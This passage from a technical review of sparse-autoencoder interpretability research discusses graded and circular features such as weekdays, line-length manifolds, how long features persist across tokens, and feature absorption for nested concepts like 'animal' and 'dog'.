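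A broad histogram is limited evidence that a feature is graded. The older sparsity penalty shrinks activations, and TopK cuts off the weak end of the distribution. Gao and colleagues also rescaled every activation vector to the same length before training. If that length is 1, a feature that always contributes 1 would have a value of 0.1 in a vector whose original length was 10, and 0.05 in one whose original length was 20. Even a zero-or-one feature could therefore look graded.

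### Presence-coding and value-coding

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between presence-coding and value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property, such as whether a token is the word "cat", that a linear classifier can read from the activations. A value-coding feature is a real number, such as a longitude or the sine of an angle, that a linear function of the activations approximates. Several value-coding features together define a space, and inputs plotted in that space can form a map or a circle.

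Presence-coding features can also form a circle. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on which words occur together, and the twelve months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. To get a shape without such correlations, they trained a small network to judge the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of the 1,000 cities appeared only once. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

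The network used these coordinates. Its accuracy was 97.9%, and still 93.2% when only the coordinate directions remained. Without those directions, accuracy fell to 22.4%, no better than guessing among four quadrants. A network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, gave a similar result with a circle instead of a map.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds apart by checking whether the arrangement follows how often the features occur together. The definitions alone cannot distinguish them, because seven evenly spaced points on a circle satisfy both. A linear probe can read the points' two coordinates, and a straight line can separate any one point from the other six. Finding out which kind a network uses requires interventions.

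### Days and months as circles

A two-dimensional feature is interesting only if it is not just a pair of one-dimensional features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and their example of parts that are never active together is dog breeds. Points spread all the way around a circle form an irreducible feature, because each coordinate restricts the other and both are usually nonzero. Real data fit these definitions only approximately, so the researchers measure how close a set of points comes to splitting in either way.

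Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The days and months also did so in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and could not say why.

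Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 143. The researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the token for the day, moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector. When they tried points throughout the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

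Finding a circle in a model does not prove that the model uses it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months too, yet it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites recent work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but does not compute with it.

### Whether anything lies between the days

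Engels and colleagues noticed that the representations of days and months formed separate clusters around a circle, which left open whether the model also represents values between them. They looked for such values in Mistral and found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

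Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this reading. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally large push outside the plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

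Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier reported smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues saw these only when they intervened at a late layer. They found the same pattern in natural text. They took web excerpts ending in a weekday, swapped in each of the other six days, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions to remove the effect of context. The activations fell into seven clusters, with few between them.

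Uncertainty about the day changed the strength of the representation but not its angle. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the ring. When the two days were equally likely, the activation was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. This is better evidence for graded strength than a histogram, because the strength varies with the certainty expressed in the text.

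On this evidence, the weekday ring looks like seven graded, mutually exclusive features that happen to lie in a circle. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be unusually likely to give this result because they are a discrete concept. The researchers leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

### Counting the characters in a line

The length of a line of text takes many more values than the day of the week. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track the number of characters since the last line break, although its input consists of tokens.

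Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for this count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. At most counts, two latents are active. When they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near their own directions.

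A feature can have a good linear fit without being one-dimensional. A linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts lie along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace. The model uses this subspace when it breaks lines. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations in the subspace with the average for another count, they changed where the model broke the line.

They explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take too many dimensions, while a straight line would make the counts hard to tell apart. A linear readout can only rise or fall along a straight line, but along a curve it can be highest at 40 characters and lower at both 30 and 50.

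This explains why a curve is efficient, but not which values end up close together. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, address this by relating the geometry of activations to the structure of the underlying concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, draw on work tracing curved shapes to symmetries in the statistics of language. They found such shapes for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B, with similar values close together. These explanations are compatible, since the data could determine which values are neighbours and the shortage of dimensions could determine how tightly the curve folds.

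### A circle covered by latents

An SAE can turn one multi-dimensional feature into several sparser latents, as it did with the ten counting latents. The effect is easy to calculate for a circle. Suppose a network has a two-dimensional feature that is on for every token, and its value is a random point on a circle of radius 1. Suppose also that an SAE covers the circle with k latents in evenly spaced directions.

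If the SAE uses only the nearest latent for each token, each latent is active on an arc covering 1/k of the circle, so its density is 1/k. The reconstruction is slightly off for points between two directions. If the SAE uses the two nearest latents, it can in principle reconstruct every point exactly, but the arcs overlap and each latent's density rises to 2/k.

| Latents k | Density, one active | Variance lost, one active | Density, two active |
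|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 18% | 50% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.03% | 2% |

One or two latents are active per token however large k is, but the density of each latent falls as k grows. Density therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, not on the network. With four latents and two active, the circle appears as two pairs of opposite dense latents, like those Sun and colleagues found. With a hundred latents, the same feature produces no dense ones, so a count of dense latents can miss features that are always on.

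Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the SAEs do cover it with ever smaller arcs, which could inflate the number of features a dictionary seems to contain. But when the distance from the centre varied as well, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which for a circle means the two opposite pairs. Real features may be closer to this second case, since distance from the centre also varied in the circles that Engels and colleagues studied. The counting latents, however, do cover a curve piece by piece. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that real SAEs mix the two solutions, with some latents specific to a small region and others active over much of the shape.

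### When only the presence is sparse

Features with graded values and more than one dimension need not contradict the superposition hypothesis. Engels and colleagues restate the hypothesis so that activations are sums of many sparse features, each of which can have a few dimensions, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues start from similar models. In all three, sparsity applies to whether a feature is present, and a feature that is present can take any value on its manifold. If each feature is present on only a small fraction q of tokens, independently of the others, the original argument for superposition still applies, although each manifold takes up more dimensions than a single direction would.

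This reply works only if q is small, and the densities of individual latents do not determine q. If two of the k latents are active whenever the circle is present, each has a density of 2q/k. A density of 1% could come from a circle that is always present, with 200 latents, or from one that is present on 5% of tokens, with 10 latents.

The number of latents active together would distinguish these cases. If a hundred latents, each with a density of 2%, were independent, 13% of tokens would have no active latents and 32% would have three or more. If the latents covered a circle that is always present, exactly two would be active on every token. If the circle were present on only a fraction q of tokens, two would be active on those tokens and none on the rest.

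Researchers first have to know which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped them by direction, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this can miss manifolds. They instead look for latents that are active together unusually often or rarely. Weak activations can also make a group look denser than it is. If each of a hundred latents is wrongly active on a different 0.1% of tokens, the group appears to be present on about 10% of them.

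The weekday ring probably passes this test, since most tokens have nothing to do with a day of the week, but the character count probably doesn't, at least in text with fixed line widths, where every token has a position in its line. Gurnee and colleagues describe the count's subspace as "densely active" and therefore expect it to share less space with other features. Removing it, however, made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, so the model's next prediction depends on the count only occasionally, even though the count is present on nearly every token.

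## Features that stay active across long stretches of text

Only some text has fixed line widths, so the character count could have a low density over a whole corpus and still be active on nearly every token of certain documents. Features for topics, languages and writing styles can behave the same way. Density is an average over tokens, so it does not distinguish activity spread thinly over all documents from activity concentrated in a few.

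### Density within a document

Suppose a topic's feature is active on every token in 1% of documents and inactive in the rest. Its density is 1% over the corpus but 100% within those documents. If a second topic's feature follows the same pattern independently, the two collide on every token of one document in 10,000. If each feature were instead active on 1% of tokens, independently of the other and from token to token, they would still collide on one token in 10,000. But in documents of 1,000 tokens, those collisions would be spread across about one document in ten, nearly always on a single token.

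The toy network would have the same loss in both cases, but the difference matters for a language model. Suppose the model detects a topic by averaging over 100 tokens. Errors that vary independently between tokens shrink to about a tenth of their size, but the error from a second topic that is active on all 100 tokens does not shrink. Averaging therefore makes long-lasting features easy to detect despite brief interference, but these features can still interfere with one another for as long as they last.

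Clustering also makes density harder to measure. For a feature active on 1% of tokens, a sample of a million independent tokens would give the density with a relative error of about 1%. If the tokens come from 1,000 documents and the feature is active throughout the documents it appears in, the relative error is about 31%, because the sample contains only about ten such documents.

### What SAEs assume about neighbouring tokens

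Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the usual SAE losses treat tokens as independent. The argument resembles the one for Olshausen and Field's method, where choosing a penalty amounted to assuming a distribution for the coefficients. Let zₜ be the list of latent values at token t and R(zₜ) the sparsity penalty on it. The assumed probability of the latents is proportional to exp(−λR), where R is the total penalty. This total is a sum over tokens, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

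P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

When a probability is a product of one factor per token, the tokens are independent under it. The factors all have the same form, so the number of active latents has the same distribution at every position. Lubana and colleagues extend the proof to TopK and BatchTopK by rewriting their limits on active latents as penalties.

This result concerns the loss, and latents can still stay active across a text. An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so if the vector carries a topic on every token, the topic's latent can be active on every token. The penalty is no lower for a latent that stays on than for one that switches on and off but is active equally often. The assumption that the number of active latents is constant holds strictly only for TopK. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can use more latents late in a text if the extra latents improve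 reconstruction more there.

Lubana and colleagues also prove that if activations vary locally in more directions than the SAE has active latents, the SAE can reconstruct them accurately only by using different latents for neighbouring activations. A smooth change in the network would then appear as a series of latents switching on and off.

### Dimension grows with position

Lubana and colleagues measured the dimension of real activations at different positions in a text to test whether their complexity stays constant, as the loss assumes. They took activations at the same position in many documents and computed the squared cosine between every pair. Their estimate of the dimension is one divided by the average of these values. If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average is 1/k and the estimate is k.

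The dimension of the activations rose steadily with position in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When Lubana and colleagues shuffled the activations within each document to make a stationary surrogate (data whose statistics do not depend on position), its dimension stayed nearly constant. They conclude that activations become denser as a text goes on and take more concepts to explain.

The evidence that the estimated dimension rises with position is convincing, but the conclusion about density doesn't follow from it. Suppose each token activates exactly one of 100 features with perpendicular directions, and the choice varies evenly across documents. The estimated dimension is 100, the same as if every token activated all 100 features with equal strength and random signs. The measure counts the directions in use across documents at a given position, so it can be high even when each token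 activates only one feature.

The estimated dimension would rise if later tokens simply differed from one another in more ways. This is likely, because a token near the start of a text has little context to distinguish it from the same token elsewhere. A change in the average activation could also contribute, because the measure does not subtract the average. If a component common to all documents makes up a tenth of the squared length, the estimate cannot exceed 100, however varied the rest is. A smaller common component would raise this limit.

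### How much context explains

Lubana and colleagues also measured how much of a token's activation lies in the subspace spanned by the activations before it. They first subtracted the average activation at that position across documents to exclude any component common to all text. With 500 preceding tokens, the subspace contained up to 80% of the variance.

Any 500-dimensional subspace would contain some of the variance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would account for about 22% of it (500/2,304). For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 dimensions, the figure is about 12%. The conference version of *Priors in Time* (2026) lists random directions and the first token as its two baselines.

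Random directions are a weak baseline because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A better baseline would be 500 activations from unrelated documents, which would cover the directions in which activations usually vary. For example, if activations were Gaussian with 2,304 dimensions and the variance of the i-th principal component were proportional to 1/i, 500 unrelated activations would explain about 70% of the variance of a new one. Belonging to the same document would then account for only about 10 of the 80 percentage points. Real activations may have a different spread of variance, so the true baseline could be well above or below 70%.

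Calling this variance "predictable" is also misleading, because the projection uses the token's own activation to choose up to 500 coefficients. Lubana and colleagues trained a more restricted model on Gemma 2 2B that reconstructs each activation only from a weighted combination of earlier ones. It explained 29% to 40% of the variance, depending on the kind of text. A more flexible model might do better, but the result suggests the predictable share is well below 80%.

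### Separating context from new information

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, splits each activation into a part predictable from context and a new part:

xₜ = D pₜ + D nₜ

Here D is the dictionary, and pₜ and nₜ are two lists of latent values. An attention layer computes pₜ by comparing the current token with earlier ones and forming a weighted combination of their codes. An ordinary SAE encoder then computes nₜ from the remainder, xₜ − D pₜ. Only nₜ has to be sparse, so the method assumes that new information is independent from token to token but allows context to persist. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE.

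The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by size, which Lubana and colleagues say agrees with the projection result. However, the two figures measure different things. The predictable part by itself explained 17% of the variance in web text, and the new part explained 66%. Variance leaves out anything constant, so a large component that hardly changes can make up most of an activation's size while explaining little of its variance.

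The predictable part follows the structure of a text. Lubana and colleagues tested it on 50 artificial stories with clear breaks between events. The predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while ordinary SAE codes generally had low similarity. In another test, they split activations into slowly and quickly changing halves. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable codes scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. Ordinary SAE codes scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they also contained some of the slow information.

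The predictable codes used about 2,000 latents but varied along only about 20 to 30 directions, compared with roughly 400 for the new part. This suggests that context changes in fairly simple ways. It doesn't show how many context features are active, because features that stay constant add almost nothing to the number of directions. If fifty features switch on at the start of a text and keep the same strengths throughout, together they add only one direction.

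### How long a latent's signal lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence one latent at a time. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. For latent j, they took the dot product pⱼ(t) of the activation at token t with the latent's decoder direction, and compared its value τ tokens after the latent was active with its value at the time:

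Rⱼ(τ) = (E[pⱼ(t + τ) | j active at t] − E[pⱼ]) / (E[pⱼ(t) | j active at t] − E[pⱼ])

E stands for an average over tokens. R is 1 if the signal is still at full strength after τ tokens and 0 if it has returned to its usual level. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, has density p, and does not overlap with any other, R equals (q − p)/(1 − p), where q is the probability that the feature is active τ tokens after an earlier activation. If the feature is rare, R is therefore close to q. A topic that stays active throughout its documents would have an R near 1, and a feature scattered independently over tokens would have an R of 0.

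Neighbouring tokens can also share features for grammatical reasons, so Luo and colleagues built a control by joining sentences from different documents, which preserves the structure within each sentence but removes the continuity between them. In natural documents, the median R was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. In the control, it fell to about zero well before that. R fell with distance τ roughly as τ^−0.32 in natural text and as τ^−0.87 to τ^−0.92 in the control. At these rates, R at 512 tokens is 14% of its value at one token in natural text and less than 0.5% in the control.

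This is good evidence that information specific to a document persists along the directions of SAE latents. It is weaker evidence that the latents' own features stay active, because the dot product also includes contributions from other features whose directions overlap with the latent's. For example, a latent for a single word could have a high R because its direction overlaps with the direction of a topic in which the word is common.

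In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues added the latents from τ tokens earlier to the SAE's reconstruction, with one fitted weight per latent. At a distance of one token, this removed 0.6–0.9% of the reconstruction error in Pythia and about 0.4% in Gemma. The gain in Gemma had nearly vanished by 16 tokens. Latents from shuffled text gave no gain, so the small improvement depends on the real context.

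Such small gains are consistent with persistent features. If a topic is still present in the current activation, the SAE can encode it from there, and an earlier code adds nothing about it. The experiment does suggest that a single earlier code would add little information to the current one.

### SAEs that allow for persistence

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assume that each token depends on two kinds of variables. High-level variables, such as the subject, stay nearly constant through a passage, while low-level ones, such as part of speech, change from token to token. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level variables and train those latents to reconstruct activations as well as they can on their own. The remaining latents add the detail.

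An extra term in the loss makes the high-level latents change slowly. For each token, this term compares the latents' values with those at the previous token of the same text and with those from other texts in the batch. The loss falls when values from the same text are more similar than values from different texts. Without the comparison with other texts, latents that never changed would satisfy this term.

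Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the latents from exam questions to identify a question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Their SAEs, which were trained without labels, did much better than ordinary ones at identifying subjects and questions, and about as well on parts of speech. When they replaced the comparison with a plain penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for subjects and 10 for questions.

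With about 20 active latents per token, these SAEs explained 75% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 76% for BatchTopK. A sparse code can therefore include slowly changing latents with almost no loss of accuracy. The slow changes are weaker evidence about the network, because the training objective produces them. Luo and colleagues also found no clear difference in R between the high-level and low-level groups. In their training run on Pythia, the high-level latents changed more abruptly than the low-level ones, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues had found.

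Luo and colleagues designed an SAE that learns how persistent each latent should be. It computes sparse activations aₜ as usual, but reconstructs the activation vector from a running average hₜ:

hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) aₜ

Each latent has its own λ, between 0 and 0.999. At λ = 0 the average is the current activation, and larger values give more weight to the past. After training, most latents were fast and a few were slow. In Pythia-160M the median λ was about 0.14 and the 95th percentile about 0.46, and the distribution hardly depended on the starting values. When all the latents had to share a single λ, it settled at about 0.04.

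The running average decays quickly even in slow latents. A latent for cosmology in Gemma has a λ of 0.918, so its running average loses half its value in about eight tokens without new activations. At the 95th percentile in Pythia, the average loses more than half its value after one token. Discussions of cosmology last much longer than eight tokens, so the latent must keep activating as the topic continues. Luo and colleagues suggest that both the running average and repeated activation help slow latents retain information.

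A low λ therefore does not mean that a feature is brief. If a feature is active at constant strength on every token, the running average settles at that strength for any λ, including zero. A high λ has a disadvantage at the start of a topic because the average rises slowly, taking 69 tokens to reach half strength at λ = 0.99. The coefficients seem more useful for ranking latents than for measuring how long they stay active. Groups of latents with higher λ had higher R. The slowest 1% of latents in Gemma identified the subject of a passage almost as well as the whole dictionary, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.83, where chance is 0.5.

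### Scattered activity

A latent for a topic need not be active on every token while the topic lasts. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, note that latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions. They instead trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation, which smooths out token-to-token variation. In one example, a chatbot gave the wrong answer to a puzzle about digits. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers, while the most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned only numbers. Der and colleagues chose their examples for contrast, so this one doesn't show how often averaging makes such a difference.

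A test by Luo and colleagues supports this. They joined four sentences on different subjects and compared the slowest latents' values at different tokens. The average similarity was 0.17 for tokens from the same sentence and 0.14 for tokens from different sentences, so activations at single tokens barely distinguished the subjects. With running averages of the same latents, the difference grew from 0.03 to 0.57.

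If a latent is active only on scattered tokens, the network's own feature may be switching on and off. The feature may also be weakly present throughout, with the SAE dropping it whenever 20 or so other latents are stronger. In that case, the latent's density would underestimate the feature's. For example, if a topic lasts through 1% of documents but its latent is active on only a fifth of their tokens, the latent's density is 0.2%, while the feature's is 1%.

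### Whether late tokens are still sparse

Persistent features break the assumption that tokens are independent. Each token could still have only a few active features, or context features could accumulate until late tokens are no longer sparse. The outcome depends on how quickly features switch off. If one token in 20 introduces a context feature and each of these features lasts for 200 tokens, the number active at once levels off at ten. If they never switched off, 500 would be active after 10,000 tokens.

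The number of dimensions that superposition needs depends heavily on how many context features, those that stay active across long stretches of text, are active at once. Suppose a network has a million features and 20 short-lived ones are active on each token. By the compressed-sensing estimate, ten additional active context features would raise the number of dimensions needed by about 44%, while 500 would raise it about 18-fold.

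Some evidence suggests that context accumulates. Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts and found that a few latents from an earlier text stayed active in later ones. An earlier workshop paper, also called *Priors in Time*, reports that SAEs recover concepts less well and reconstruct activations less accurately as a text goes on. This decline would be expected if later tokens had more active features than the SAE's budget allowed. It could also occur if later tokens had equally few active features but a wider variety of them, since a dictionary of fixed size would then miss more.

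Luo and colleagues' reconstruction results support the view that few features are active on each token. In Gemma, the running averages explained 72.5% of the variance with about 560 nonzero entries per token, while a BatchTopK SAE explained 72.9% with about 20. The 40 largest entries in the running averages explained 71.8% on their own. Most of the other entries were small remnants of earlier activations and contributed almost nothing. But these SAEs left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained, which could include many weak context features. They were also trained on sequences of only 256 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about documents of many thousands of tokens.

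A more direct test would hold reconstruction accuracy fixed and compare how many latents an SAE needs at token 50 and at token 5,000. The test would only measure whether the number rises, so it would not require knowing the correct L0. It should also separate tokens by kind, because a transformer can retrieve information from earlier tokens through attention and does not have to copy every context feature to every later token. Luo and colleagues found that slower latents are more often active on punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones on nouns. If models store much of their context on tokens such as full stops and commas, those tokens could have many more active features than the rest, and an average over all tokens would hide the difference.

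## Nested and co-occurring concepts

Features that stay active through a document make neighbouring tokens depend on one another. Features on the same token can also be dependent because of what they mean. Every dog is an animal, so a feature for "dog" should be active only when the feature for "animal" is too. In such a pair, the general concept is called the parent and the specific one the child.

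If a parent concept such as "animal" is active on a fraction p of tokens and a child concept such as "dog" on a fraction q, independence would make them active together on a fraction pq. Because "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, the actual fraction is q. If "animal" is active on 2% of tokens, the two occur together fifty times as often as they would if they were independent, however rare "dog" is.

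### A parent and child in one dimension

The earlier two-feature calculation gives a loss of q/3 for storing a nested pair in opposite directions, because both features are active together with probability q. Keeping only the parent gives a loss of q/3 − q²/4, which is smaller for every q above zero. A network should therefore never store a parent and its child in opposite directions.

The calculation rules out only one arrangement. The network could instead tilt the parent's direction slightly towards the child, so that it reads a little of the child whenever the parent is active. The table compares the losses, in thousandths, for a parent with a density of 10%. The tilted losses assume the best angle and no biases.

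| Child's density | Opposite, if independent | Opposite, nested | Child dropped | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.67 | 16.67 | 16.04 | 9.98 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 6.67 | 6.57 | 5.76 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 3.33 | 3.31 | 3.13 |

Tilting beats dropping the child concept in every row, although the gain is small when the child is rare. At a child density of 2%, the best tilt is about 10 degrees.

With more dimensions, the network could pair concepts from different families, putting "animal" opposite "piano" in one dimension and "musical instrument" opposite "dog" in another. If animals and instruments occur independently, each dimension has the low loss in the "if independent" column, even though both families are nested. A child concept only needs to avoid overlapping with its own ancestors. A concept with ten ancestors could be at right angles to all of them and still lie anywhere in the remaining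 2,294 of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. Siblings such as "dog" and "cat" rarely describe the same thing, so they can overlap with little loss. Nesting therefore restricts which features can share a direction much more than it restricts how many features fit.

Nested pairs can be easier to store than independent ones. If both features are either 0 or 1, their sum h is 0 for neither, 1 for the parent alone and 2 for both. ReLU(h − 1) then gives the child exactly, and ReLU(h) − ReLU(h − 1) gives the parent exactly. Independent features cannot share a dimension this way, because a sum of 1 could mean either of them. The toy network has only one ReLU per output, so it cannot compute the parent like this, but a network with another layer could.

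### How absorption works

Nesting causes more trouble for SAEs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that a parent concept's latent often fails to activate on tokens where a child concept's latent is active, a failure they named absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes absorption in terms of sets. The inputs that contain the child are a subset of those that contain the parent, and absorption occurs when the parent's latent does not activate on part of that subset.

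Suppose the network represents "animal" and "dog" with perpendicular unit vectors a and d. A token about a cat has the activation a, and a token about a dog has the activation a + d. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents to reconstruct the dog token's activation.

The SAE can save activity by changing two of its weights. It adds some of the animal direction to what the dog latent writes, which becomes d + δa. It also subtracts some of the dog direction from what the animal latent reads, which becomes a − δd. On a dog token, the animal latent now has the value 1 − δ and the dog latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

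(1 − δ)a + (d + δa) = a + d

The reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1, but the total activity is 2 − δ, so a sparsity penalty pushes δ up to 1. At that point, the animal latent does not activate on dogs, and the dog latent outputs both the animal and dog directions.

In their proof, Chanin and colleagues let the dog latent's direction grow longer as δ rises. If every dictionary direction must have length 1, as in the standard SAE described earlier, the dog latent's value has to rise to √2 at full absorption. Total activity on a dog token then falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so the sparsity penalty still favors absorption, but less strongly.

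Chanin and colleagues tested this on four features at right angles, one with a density of 25% and three with a density of 5%. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features. A weaker form of absorption remained when the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time.

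Absorption distorts the statistics that researchers use to test the toy model's assumptions. In this example, the parent feature has a density of 25%, but its latent has a density of only 20%. The two latents are also never active together, even though the parent feature is present whenever the child is. An SAE can therefore make general concepts look rarer than they are and make nested concepts look mutually exclusive.

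Training may not find the absorbed solution in harder cases. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 3,500 SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, with the share of features in nested pairs ranging from none to all. In theory, the best dictionary for a single pair has one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child combined. No SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the criterion for such a merger. In the main experiment, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. They did no better when no features were nested, so the failure probably has little to do with hierarchy. Up to eight features were active at once on average, which may have been too many for SAEs of this kind in 64 dimensions.

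### Measuring absorption with first letters

Spelling provides a hierarchy with known answers, because every "short" token starts with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe to predict a token's first letter from its activation. They looked for Gemma Scope latents that also identified the first letter. No SAE matched the probe. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents that were usually right when active but missed many tokens, and SAEs with a high L0 had the opposite problem.

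One latent at layer 3 seemed to respond to tokens starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active on this token as the first latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers measured how much each latent raised the score of the correct letter above the average for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. After they took the S direction out of the "short" latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect.

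The probe could still read the first letter of "short" from the activation, and the model still used the probe's direction to spell the word. The network therefore represented the parent feature, but the SAE failed to activate the latent for it.

The absorption rate generalises this test. Chanin and colleagues collected tokens where the probe identified the first letter correctly but the main latents for that letter did not activate. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

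Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including TopK SAEs and SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is only weakened. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already copied the first letter to another token by then.

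### When merging pays

The proof that absorption lowers the loss assumes that the parent always has the same strength. If its strength varies, turning off its latent loses information. Suppose that each active latent adds λ to the loss, and that the parent's strength has variance s² on tokens where the child is present at a fixed strength. Keeping both latents active adds 2λ to the loss. Turning off the parent's latent and having the child's latent supply the parent's average strength adds λ + s². This gives a lower loss when λ is greater than s², so if the parent's strength doesn't vary, any λ above zero is enough.

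Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength under the older sparsity penalty, which grows with total activity. With both features at full strength, the parent's latent was partly suppressed, with a value of 0.22 instead of 1. When they lowered the parent's strength to 0.75, its latent switched off completely.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for a different kind of merging, which they also call absorption. In their case the parent's latent replaces the latents of its children. A family shares the direction v, and child i has the direction v + αrᵢ, where the rᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to v and to one another. If k children are active at once, the activation is

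x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

An SAE with one latent per child reconstructs x exactly at a cost of λk. An SAE that uses only the parent's latent pays λ once but loses everything that distinguishes the children, an error of α²k. Using the parent alone is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for two active children and 1.25α² for five, and it approaches α² as the number of active children grows. With one active child, merging never helps, because it saves no latents. Training on a token that mentions a single animal therefore doesn't push an SAE to replace "dog" with "animal", though it does push the SAE to turn off "animal".

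The evidence that real SAEs follow this threshold is limited. In artificial data, the observed thresholds were within 15% of the formula in all 30 settings, but this check compared the losses of the two codes directly, without training SAEs. Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

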